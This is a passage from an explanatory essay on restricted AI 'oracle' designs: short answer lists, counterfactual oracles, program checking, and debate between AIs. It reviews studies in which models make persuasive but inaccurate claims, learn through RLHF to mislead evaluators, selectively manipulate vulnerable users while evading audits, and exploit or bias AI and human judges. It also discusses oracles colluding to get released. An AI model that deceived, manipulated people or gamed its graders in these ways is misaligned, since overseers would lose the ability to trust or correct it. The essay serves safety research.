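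The same method added only about 0.6 points to the leading commercial models, perhaps because the replies each model wrote at a given turn were too similar for the choice to matter much. Choosing among messages therefore works on real readers, but the gain depends on how much the messages differ and how well the system predicts reactions. An oracle might predict reactions far better than today's systems, which do so crudely.

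The more persuasive systems were also less accurate. By the researchers' test, about 81 per cent of all claims were accurate. For one version of GPT-4o, the figure was 62 per cent when it was instructed to rely on information and 78 per cent with other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by nearly 16 points, with about 30 per cent of its claims inaccurate. The errors may be a by-product of making so many claims, since telling a model to make things up did not make it more persuasive.

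Readers were poor at noticing the errors. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a partner's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether people felt their partner had lied or made things up. They also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones.

Fact-checking would catch such errors but not selective framing. Each AI had instructions to argue for one position, so even its accurate claims were chosen to support that position. The experiments therefore show that one-sided information persuades people, but they don't show how much of the effect comes from what the AI left out.

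### Errors learned from human approval

In those experiments, researchers told the systems to persuade. A system may also learn to persuade without anyone intending it. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a program learns to predict which ones people will prefer, and developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the program scores highly. This rewards answers that look right to people, even if they are wrong.

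Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested the effect of RLHF using questions about long stories and programming problems. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story and ten minutes to judge a program. They approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers after RLHF, but the answers were barely more accurate. Evaluators also accepted wrong answers more often, by about 24 points for the stories and 18 for the programs. The models had learned to select or invent supporting quotations, and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try.

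Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious flaws in the code, which they describe in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* The training software had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The program that scored the answers was not given the story. A model trained this way can learn to sound convincing but not to answer correctly. When they used a newer model and supplied the full stories, training raised its accuracy from 49 to 72 per cent. They repeated only one of the three set-ups, and without human evaluators. They accept that training on approval gives a system an incentive to mislead, but doubt that the original results show how strongly ordinary training produces this behaviour.

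Part of the flawed set-up may be realistic for an oracle. People who ask a question that humans can't answer resemble the scoring program that never saw the story, because they can judge only whether the argument sounds convincing. But the oracle, unlike the model with the shortened stories, might well know the right answer. Chandna and colleagues gave both the model and the scorer the full stories, so their result doesn't show what a well-informed system learns from an uninformed grader.

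Training on users' reactions may be riskier than training on the judgments of paid evaluators. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. An auditor who read 50 randomly chosen conversations would have about a 36 per cent chance of seeing none with a vulnerable user. Because the users were simulated, the study shows what such training can reward but not how easily a system could identify vulnerable people. It still suggests that an oracle's owners should worry more about their most persuadable reader than their average one.

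### Giving a second AI a reason to object

A competing AI would have a reason to look for what the oracle left out, unlike an interpreter that only restated the oracle's answer. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving and colleagues proposed that two equally capable AIs argue for different answers to a question while a judge, usually a person, decides which has the better case. The winner gets the reward. The judge may be able to follow the argument even without being able to answer the question alone. The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than exposing a lie.

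Debate between two AIs could counter selective framing. If one AI recommended new pumps in a report that gave a cheap repair only half a line, its opponent would have good reason to quote that half-line and explain what it means. This works only if the opponent knows about the repair and the judge sees that it matters.

The two AIs must also have opposing interests. They do during a debate, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But if their messages together persuaded the judge to release them both, and each then collected the highest reward, both would profit from cooperating, like the two oracles that each supply half of a dangerous message. As with the short list, both rewards must therefore be final as soon as the judge decides, and neither system can care about anything that happens afterwards. Using systems from different developers would make a shared hidden preference less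 likely, though systems that learned from much the same text might still share one.

In a debate between two AIs, each still tries to persuade the reader, because the reader decides who wins. When Irving and colleagues proposed debate, they had tested it only in a simple experiment with images of handwritten digits. They wrote that finding out whether it works with human judges, including biased ones, would take significant research.

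### Debates before human judges

Early tests of debate gave mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, reviews several of them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges who could see little of a story reached better verdicts after hearing skilled people debate a question about it, but the benefit disappeared when GPT-4 replaced the debaters. Another test, in which AIs argued about code before judges who could not program, gave mostly negative results.

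Later models were better debaters, and *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges were more accurate when the debaters were stronger. This is encouraging because it suggests that skill at arguing can help the honest side more than the dishonest one.

In these story experiments, the debaters had read a text that the judges had not. The judges lacked information, but their reasoning was unimpaired. Someone reading a superintelligent oracle's answers would have less information than the oracle and would also reason less well.

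Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, relied on a difference in ability instead. They recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life, and chose them so that about half began with a false belief about the subject. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had similarly compared judges with different prior beliefs, using claims about COVID-19. In the 2026 experiment, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite statements, each taking three turns of up to 100 words. For comparison, other judges questioned a single AI that argued for one statement, which was sometimes true and sometimes false.

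Judges who read a debate chose the true statement 41.3 per cent of the time beforehand and 57.6 per cent afterwards. Judges who questioned a single AI went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, a difference well within chance, and ended up no more accurate than if they had guessed. This second group is the closer match for someone reading one oracle's answers.

The benefit of debate is less certain than the two results suggest. The groups started from different levels, and with about 100 judges in each, the nine-point gap between their final scores could easily be due to chance. After a debate, judges were still wrong more than four times in ten. If their errors were independent, it would take a majority vote of about 70 judges to reach the right answer 90 per cent of the time. But judges who had all read the same misleading argument would not make independent errors.

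Other results suggest how owners could get more accurate verdicts from a debate. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts by voting, with more weight for confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. Letting the judges discuss the case after the debate did not improve accuracy. Among judges who read a debate and then rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75 per cent were right, though only about 28 per cent of judges were that confident. A water board could therefore act only when most readers were confident, and treat the other questions as unanswered.

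### Rhetoric inside a debate

A debater might win by exploiting the judge's habits of thought. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested this with detective stories that had known culprits. One AI accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers rewrote the speeches of one side, sometimes the truthful one and sometimes the other, using one of four tricks: placing favourable information first, using faulty logic, adding technical jargon, or padding the argument. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the culprit, with a small bonus for being right.

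The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2). All four tricks seemed to help, but there were too few judges to establish the effect of any one of them.

Two features of the experiment probably made the tricks look stronger than they would be in a real debate. The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it changed the verdict of at least one AI judge and moved none the other way. They also left the other side's speeches unchanged, so the opponent never pointed out the faulty logic or said the jargon meant nothing, as an opponent in a real debate would be expected to do. The experiment shows that judges respond to unchallenged tricks, but it didn't test how much of the effect survives a good reply.

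If both sides used tricks equally well, their effects might cancel out. But a trick could favour the wrong side, for example because a false account is simpler than the truth, or because the truthful AI was trained to avoid rhetoric.

### Letting an AI judge the debate

Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a weaker AI as the judge. Carro and colleagues found that this worked less reliably. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85 to 79 per cent, a drop that could be chance, and a small open model's from 72 to 48 per cent. In panels of identical AI judges, outnumbered judges gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong, so agreement was a poor sign of truth. Panels of different models did not have this problem.

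AI judges can also be misled when they hear only one side. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes judges that accepted a plausible but wrong account when nobody argued against it. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models and formats, at least 70 per cent of the judges' mistakes were of this kind, and the rest were rejections of correct answers. Opponents sometimes invented objections, more often about programming problems than about abstract puzzles.

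Developers might use debate to train systems, instead of having people read every exchange. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), one AI proposes a solution, another criticises it, the first replies and an AI judge decides. Carro and colleagues say this is the first evidence that systems trained this way exploit flaws in the scoring less than systems given ordinary training on AI feedback. They also cite a 2026 experiment on mathematical problems in which debate training improved accuracy but the debaters learned to exploit the judge. Using an AI judge may therefore save human effort without removing the incentive to manipulate the judge.

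### Experiments that would settle more

All these debate experiments used questions whose answers the researchers already knew, so that they could score the judges. The most important questions for an oracle may not have known answers. For example, whether a city should accept more expensive water in return for a restored river depends partly on what people value, so researchers have no answer key for checking whether a persuasive answer misled them. *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a collection of brief posts, suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, the question of what philosophical reasoning is and how it makes progress. If so, better training would protect readers only on questions with checkable answers.

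For factual questions, a better experiment would give people a real duty. An organisation could hire staff for several months, train them to recognise manipulation, and pay them partly for keeping a specific rule, such as never connecting a certain device. Their daily work would require reading an AI's answers. The researchers would secretly instruct some AIs to get staff to break the rule and give the rest no such goal. Some staff would see only answers chosen from a short list, others would read reports, and others would talk freely with the AI, with or without an opposing AI. The researchers would measure how often staff broke the rule, which matters more to an oracle's owners than how much staff changed their opinions.

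Even a good result would leave some risk. If none of 300 people broke the rule, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 per cent, and at that rate the chance of at least one breach in 100 independent attempts would be 63 per cent. The result would also apply only to the AI tested, since a weak persuader's failure would be little evidence that a stronger one would fail. But if a present-day system got trained staff to break the rule, that would be good reason to expect a superintelligence to do at least as well.

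A cheaper experiment could directly test whether slanted summaries like those in the JANUS study change anyone's decisions. Researchers could give officials either a neutral or a slanted summary of the same evidence, both accurate in every sentence, and compare their decisions. The size of the difference would show how sensitive readers are to wording. In the earlier example of the 1,024 summaries, that sensitivity largely determined how much the oracle gained.

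## How much useful work the safer designs allow

A restricted oracle is worth building only if people can get valuable work from it, and writers on oracles disagree about that too. In their 2012 paper, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom advise people to prefer specific questions whose answers they can check and whose effects they can reverse. They contrast asking for a better bulldozer with asking for a new world economy. Engineers could test the new bulldozer and go back to the old model if it broke down. Nobody could test a new world economy that way, and undoing it might do as much damage as introducing it. A plan covering so many subjects would also give the oracle wide latitude in what to write.

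Reversibility is easy to misjudge, because people who stop using a machine still know how to build it. Wentworth's garage fusion generator is specific, and its owner can check that it works and switch it off, but the published plans stay in circulation.

### A contest for good questions

Armstrong offered prizes for questions that would be both valuable and safe to ask an oracle. His *Contest* (2019) promised $350 for the best question to ask a counterfactual oracle, $350 for the best one to ask a low-bandwidth oracle (one that picks from a short list), and $300 for interesting ideas that didn't quite work. Entrants had to say how long each episode would last and how the operators would determine the oracle's reward at the end. The oracle could be run only once per episode. Armstrong admitted that to stay safe, people have to give up asking whatever they like and holding long discussions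 to clarify what a question means.

Wei Dai proposed asking a counterfactual oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on a research forum over some future period. If an erasure event hid the prediction, the researchers would write as usual, and a program would score the prediction by its similarity to the highest-rated posts. Readers would therefore get early access to roughly what they and their colleagues would have written anyway.

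The time saved could be large. Suppose each question covers six months and one answer in 100 is erased. The researchers lose six months to unaided work after each erasure, which averages under two days per question. They could also read the first batch of posts and ask what people would write next after reading it. Ten questions in a row would give them five years of posts, with about a 90 per cent chance of no erasure. But the posts would be no better than people could write, and the oracle might gain by attacking the program that measures similarity. Another reader asked what would happen if a second AI had written some of the posts to manipulate people. Wei Dai suggested predicting a private forum instead.

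The forum member cousin_it suggested a more general version. The owner promises that if the oracle's answer stays hidden, they will wait a week and then write the most useful message they can to their past self. The oracle predicts that message, which could contain scientific papers or the locations of disasters. cousin_it then found a flaw in the idea. If the owner could consult another oracle during that week, the message could pass on what that oracle predicted about the week after, and so on into the distant future. A hostile AI that arose anywhere along this chain could write a message that the predictions would pass back to the present.

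Suppose the chance that such an AI arises is 1 in 1,000 in any given week. A single weekly message would carry a risk of at most 1 in 1,000, but a chain of 520 messages covering ten years would carry a risk of up to 41 per cent. cousin_it accepted the simple remedy of stopping all oracle use for the period the hidden prediction was meant to cover. This breaks the chain after one step but doesn't protect against a hostile AI that arises within that step.

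"Plan Criticism", an entry by the forum member William_S, uses a low-bandwidth oracle to look for mistakes in a plan for building safe AI. People first list possible lines of criticism, such as open questions and ways the plan might fail. The oracle picks one, and the people pick another at random. They spend a fixed period thinking about both, then reward the oracle if they judge its pick more useful.

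A few bits can save a lot of work. Suppose there are 32 lines of criticism, only one of them leads to a fatal flaw, and the team can investigate two a month. Working in random order, the team would take eight or nine months on average to reach the right one. With a perfect oracle, they would take one month and still do all the reasoning themselves. The scheme can find only flaws that people recognise once they look in the right place, because the oracle gets no reward for a flaw the team fails to see.

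Wei Dai's "Pre-Crime 2" asks a low-bandwidth oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress. Each permitted answer gives map coordinates and a place to look, such as a basement. Investigators search there, carry out a more intrusive search if they find enough evidence, and reward the oracle according to how serious the crime is. Wei Dai described the result as a minimally intrusive police state, so the system's safety would depend heavily on who owned it. The list of permitted answers is also much longer than it looks. If it covered the Earth in ten-metre squares, with 100 places to look in each, an answer would carry about 49 bits. Even if it covered only a city of 1,000 square kilometres, an answer would carry about 30.

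Armstrong announced the winners in *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* in June 2020. Wei Dai won the counterfactual prize and shared the low-bandwidth prize with William_S, and cousin_it received $150 for finding the flaw in the chain of messages. Armstrong wrote that the best counterfactual entries used the oracle to speed up difficult human work by having it report what people would have achieved if they had done the work themselves.

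That approach limits the oracle to what people could achieve. Another prize-winning entry tried to raise the limit by letting people consult the oracle on smaller questions while they answered a main question themselves, with the oracle's own answer to it erased. A different entrant worried that an oracle might slant the smaller answers to make the main one easier to predict. Hiding every smaller answer as well would prevent this, but people would then have to do all the work by hand. If each question led to ten smaller ones, there would be 100,000 questions five levels down.

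### A design delivered five bits at a time

The cost of a short list is easiest to see with a long answer. Armstrong and O'Rourke use five bits as an example of a length that owners might trust, and they allow several short answers in a row only if people verify and reward each one before asking for the next. Suppose the city wants a pump design that takes 2,000 bits to describe, roughly the information in a page of English prose. It would need

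$$\frac{2{,}000}{5} = 400$$

steps. If a ten-minute simulation could verify each step, the checks would take less than three days. If each one needed a week of laboratory tests, they would take nearly eight years. Someone would also have to write 400 lists of 32 options, or 12,800 options in all.

People who can verify every step could also manage without the oracle, but they would need more tests. If one option in each list is right and they test the options one after another, they will find it after 16.5 tests on average. The city could therefore have reached the same design without the oracle in about 6,600 tests instead of 400.

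A longer list of options saves more tests. With ten-bit answers, the city would need only 200 steps, and the oracle would save about 500 tests at each step. But if the owners draw the options at random from ordinary answers, each extra bit roughly doubles both the work saved at each step and the upper limit on the harm the oracle can do.

Each step also has to be testable on its own. Engineers can test a pump's seals without its motor, but they may not know whether they chose the right impeller until they put the casing around it. An undetected mistake also becomes more likely as the number of steps grows. If the oracle chose badly at one step in 20, and the tests missed one bad choice in 20, the chance of at least one undetected mistake in 400 steps would be about 63 per cent.

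A program that checks the finished design against exact conditions would avoid the 400 steps, but the city would then have to write down every condition that mattered before seeing any design.

### Forecasting as the best case

A counterfactual oracle is best suited to forecasting, because the answer can be a single number, the event happens whether or not anyone reads the forecast, and a simple program can score the forecast against the outcome. One contest entry asked the oracle to answer every question on the forecasting site Metaculus due to resolve before a certain date. If an erasure event occurred, the oracle's reward would be the points its answers would have earned on the site.

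AI systems became good at such forecasting questions during 2026. In February, Metaculus (2026) reported that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI might overtake them by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting records. On 5 September, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

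Each of these results has weaknesses. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and had to extrapolate to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this compares improving machines with a fixed human score, though Good Judgment sells human forecasts and so has an interest in the outcome. Metaculus Cup entrants are not necessarily the best forecasters in the world. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company likens such tournaments to exhibition matches.

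*The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) examined questions for which ForecastBench gave entrants the current price on a prediction market, where people bet on events. Of the 527 forecasters tested, 442 did worse than that price, and none reliably beat it. Some companies have made money betting against such markets, but companies that lost money are probably less likely to publicise their results. AI forecasters are still clearly useful, particularly on the many questions that have no market price.

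The companies' systems aren't counterfactual oracles, since customers read and act on their forecasts. In principle, though, a developer could train a similar system only on answers that nobody had seen. Training it on past events would be quicker but riskier. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026) warns that studies testing AI on past events often leak information about the outcomes to the AI, which makes it look better than it is.

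Decision-makers often want to know what will happen if they take some action, which is a harder kind of forecast, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. About a year before that article appeared, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on these conditional questions. The experts interviewed for the article thought that AI was still behind the best human forecasters on them.

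A good conditional forecast can still mislead about an action's effects. If cities tend to buy new pumps after a bad drought, a forecast of water shortages in cities that buy them will be high because of the drought, even if the pumps help. Armstrong's contest post avoids this problem with random choice, using the example of a funder choosing among research teams. If the oracle's answer stays hidden, the funder picks two teams at random, funds both for a year and compares them. Because the choice is random, it can't reflect anything else that affects the result.

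The drawback is that the oracle would rarely be graded on any particular team. With 1,000 teams and one answer in 100 erased, its forecast for a given team would be graded about once in 50,000 runs.

Long-range questions have a similar problem, because the oracle can't earn its reward for a forecast about 2050 until 2050. Questions about AI are also hard, and people worried about AI would most like to ask those. In the summer of 2026, for example, leading forecasters gave AI only a 5 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematical questions, that year. OpenAI announced a solution to one in September.

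The safest forecast is a bare number, which is awkward to use. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking a system made by the company FutureSearch whether Americans' rate of colds and similar infections would halve by 2040. It answered 7 per cent and gave nearly 200 words of reasons, such as the failure of 50 years of work on vaccines. A whole percentage carries fewer than seven bits, and the reasons carry perhaps a thousand. Reasons help people spot mistakes and, according to Hindustan Times, help persuade decision-makers. But a counterfactual oracle rewarded only for its number would have no incentive to make its reasons honest, so a cautious owner would leave them out.

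### Whether checkable answers are too weak to matter

Yudkowsky argues that restrictions of this kind make an oracle useless for the purpose that matters most. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, first published in 2022, he assumes that someone will eventually build a dangerous AI unless a safer one first makes that impossible. He calls an action large enough to do this a pivotal act. If people can't already perform such an act, the AI's plan for it must rely on facts they don't know, so they can't work out all its effects in advance. He concludes that "there is no pivotal output of an AGI that is humanly checkable".

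He compares the reader to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. They wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws nobody had discovered yet.

People can sometimes check a result without understanding it. If they were given a design for an air conditioner, they could build it and feel the cold air, but this test would confirm only the effect they had asked about. Real air conditioners cooled rooms for about four decades before scientists realised that some of the gases used in them could damage the ozone layer. Machine-checked proofs are an exception to this limit, because a proof can be certain even when it is far beyond what people could find. But using a proof in the world brings back all the uncertainty about consequences.

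Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He thinks the search for a single pivotal act is a mistake, and that AI systems could reduce the danger gradually by speeding up research on AI safety, demonstrating the risk convincingly, and using up opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow quickly. He also thinks checking an idea is much easier than having it in almost every field of research. He says he states most of his disagreements without argument, so this last claim rests on general experience. The studies of persuasion are evidence against it for some tasks, since readers noticed few of the false claims an AI made.

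The two positions conflict less than they seem to when applied to an oracle. Yudkowsky's argument is about a single output that settles everything, whereas an oracle that criticises plans or proves lemmas makes many small contributions. Whether those are enough depends on how much time there is. Suppose researchers would need ten years to learn how to build a safe AI, and a restricted oracle would double their speed. They would finish in five years instead of ten, so the oracle would make the difference only if a dangerous AI was due between five and ten years from now.

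### What customers will pay for

An oracle's owners will also face pressure to loosen the restrictions, because people can do more with a system that answers freely or acts for them. Forecasting already shows this pressure. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch delivers one in ten minutes for a few dollars. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that hedge funds are the quickest to buy, and that another company, Mantic, has worked for the British government.

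At those prices, even a low-cost precaution looks expensive relative to the forecast. If a forecast is worth $500 to a customer and one in 100 is erased, the customer loses an average of $5 per forecast, which may be as much as the forecast costs. A contest entrant suggested that providers could insure customers against erasures, but the premium would still make their forecasts more expensive than those of a rival that erased nothing.

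Some customers would not want the protection that erasure provides. Mantic's co-founder says that its customers already use its forecasts in trading, which probably has a small effect on markets. A fund that had bet against a company would gain if a forecast of the company's ruin came true because investors believed it. Funds may also pass forecasts straight to a trading program, in which case nobody reads the answer, but the system becomes an agent that trades through the program.

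Hürriyet Daily News also reports that the most advanced forecasting systems now write their own questions. This saves customers work, but it removes one of the original reasons for thinking an oracle safe, which was that people chose what to ask.

Customers sometimes prefer the more restricted design. When mistakes are expensive and customers can state exactly what they want, they may pay for answers that a program has checked. Companies are already building tools for machine-checked mathematics. There is less demand for hidden answers and short lists, so those designs would probably need support from governments or developers willing to accept lower profits.

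### The designs compared

The table below assumes that each design is asked questions that suit it. "If it works" means that training has produced the system its designers intended.

| Design | What people can ask | Main cost | Manipulation | Selective framing | Information hazards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short list of answers | Questions with a few prepared answers that people can soon grade | Someone must write the list, and long answers take hundreds of steps | Reduced to slight pushes | Little room, unless the oracle drafted the options | Blocks blueprints, but not ideas or hints about where to look |
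| Sampling from ordinary answers | Questions that experts sometimes answer well | Little help on questions that almost no expert could answer | Limited to a multiple of the ordinary level | Limited in the same way | Limited in the same way |
| Checking by a program | Problems that people can state exactly | No explanations, and every condition must be written down first | Blocks false claims, but the oracle may choose among valid answers | None in the wording if people see only the checked part | Remain |
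| Counterfactual oracle | Forecasts and other questions that a machine can grade later | Some answers are lost, and the rest describe a world where nobody read them | No motive, if it works | No motive, if it works | Remain |
| Predictor without goals | The probability of precisely worded claims | People must supply the claims, and nobody can yet confirm that the system has no goals | No motive, if it works, but people can use it to manipulate others | No motive, if it works | Remain |
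| Debate with a second AI | Questions whose arguments a judge can follow | Judges' time, and frequent wrong verdicts in experiments so far | Remains, because each side tries to persuade | Reduced when the opponent notices what is missing | Remain, and two systems may reveal more than one |
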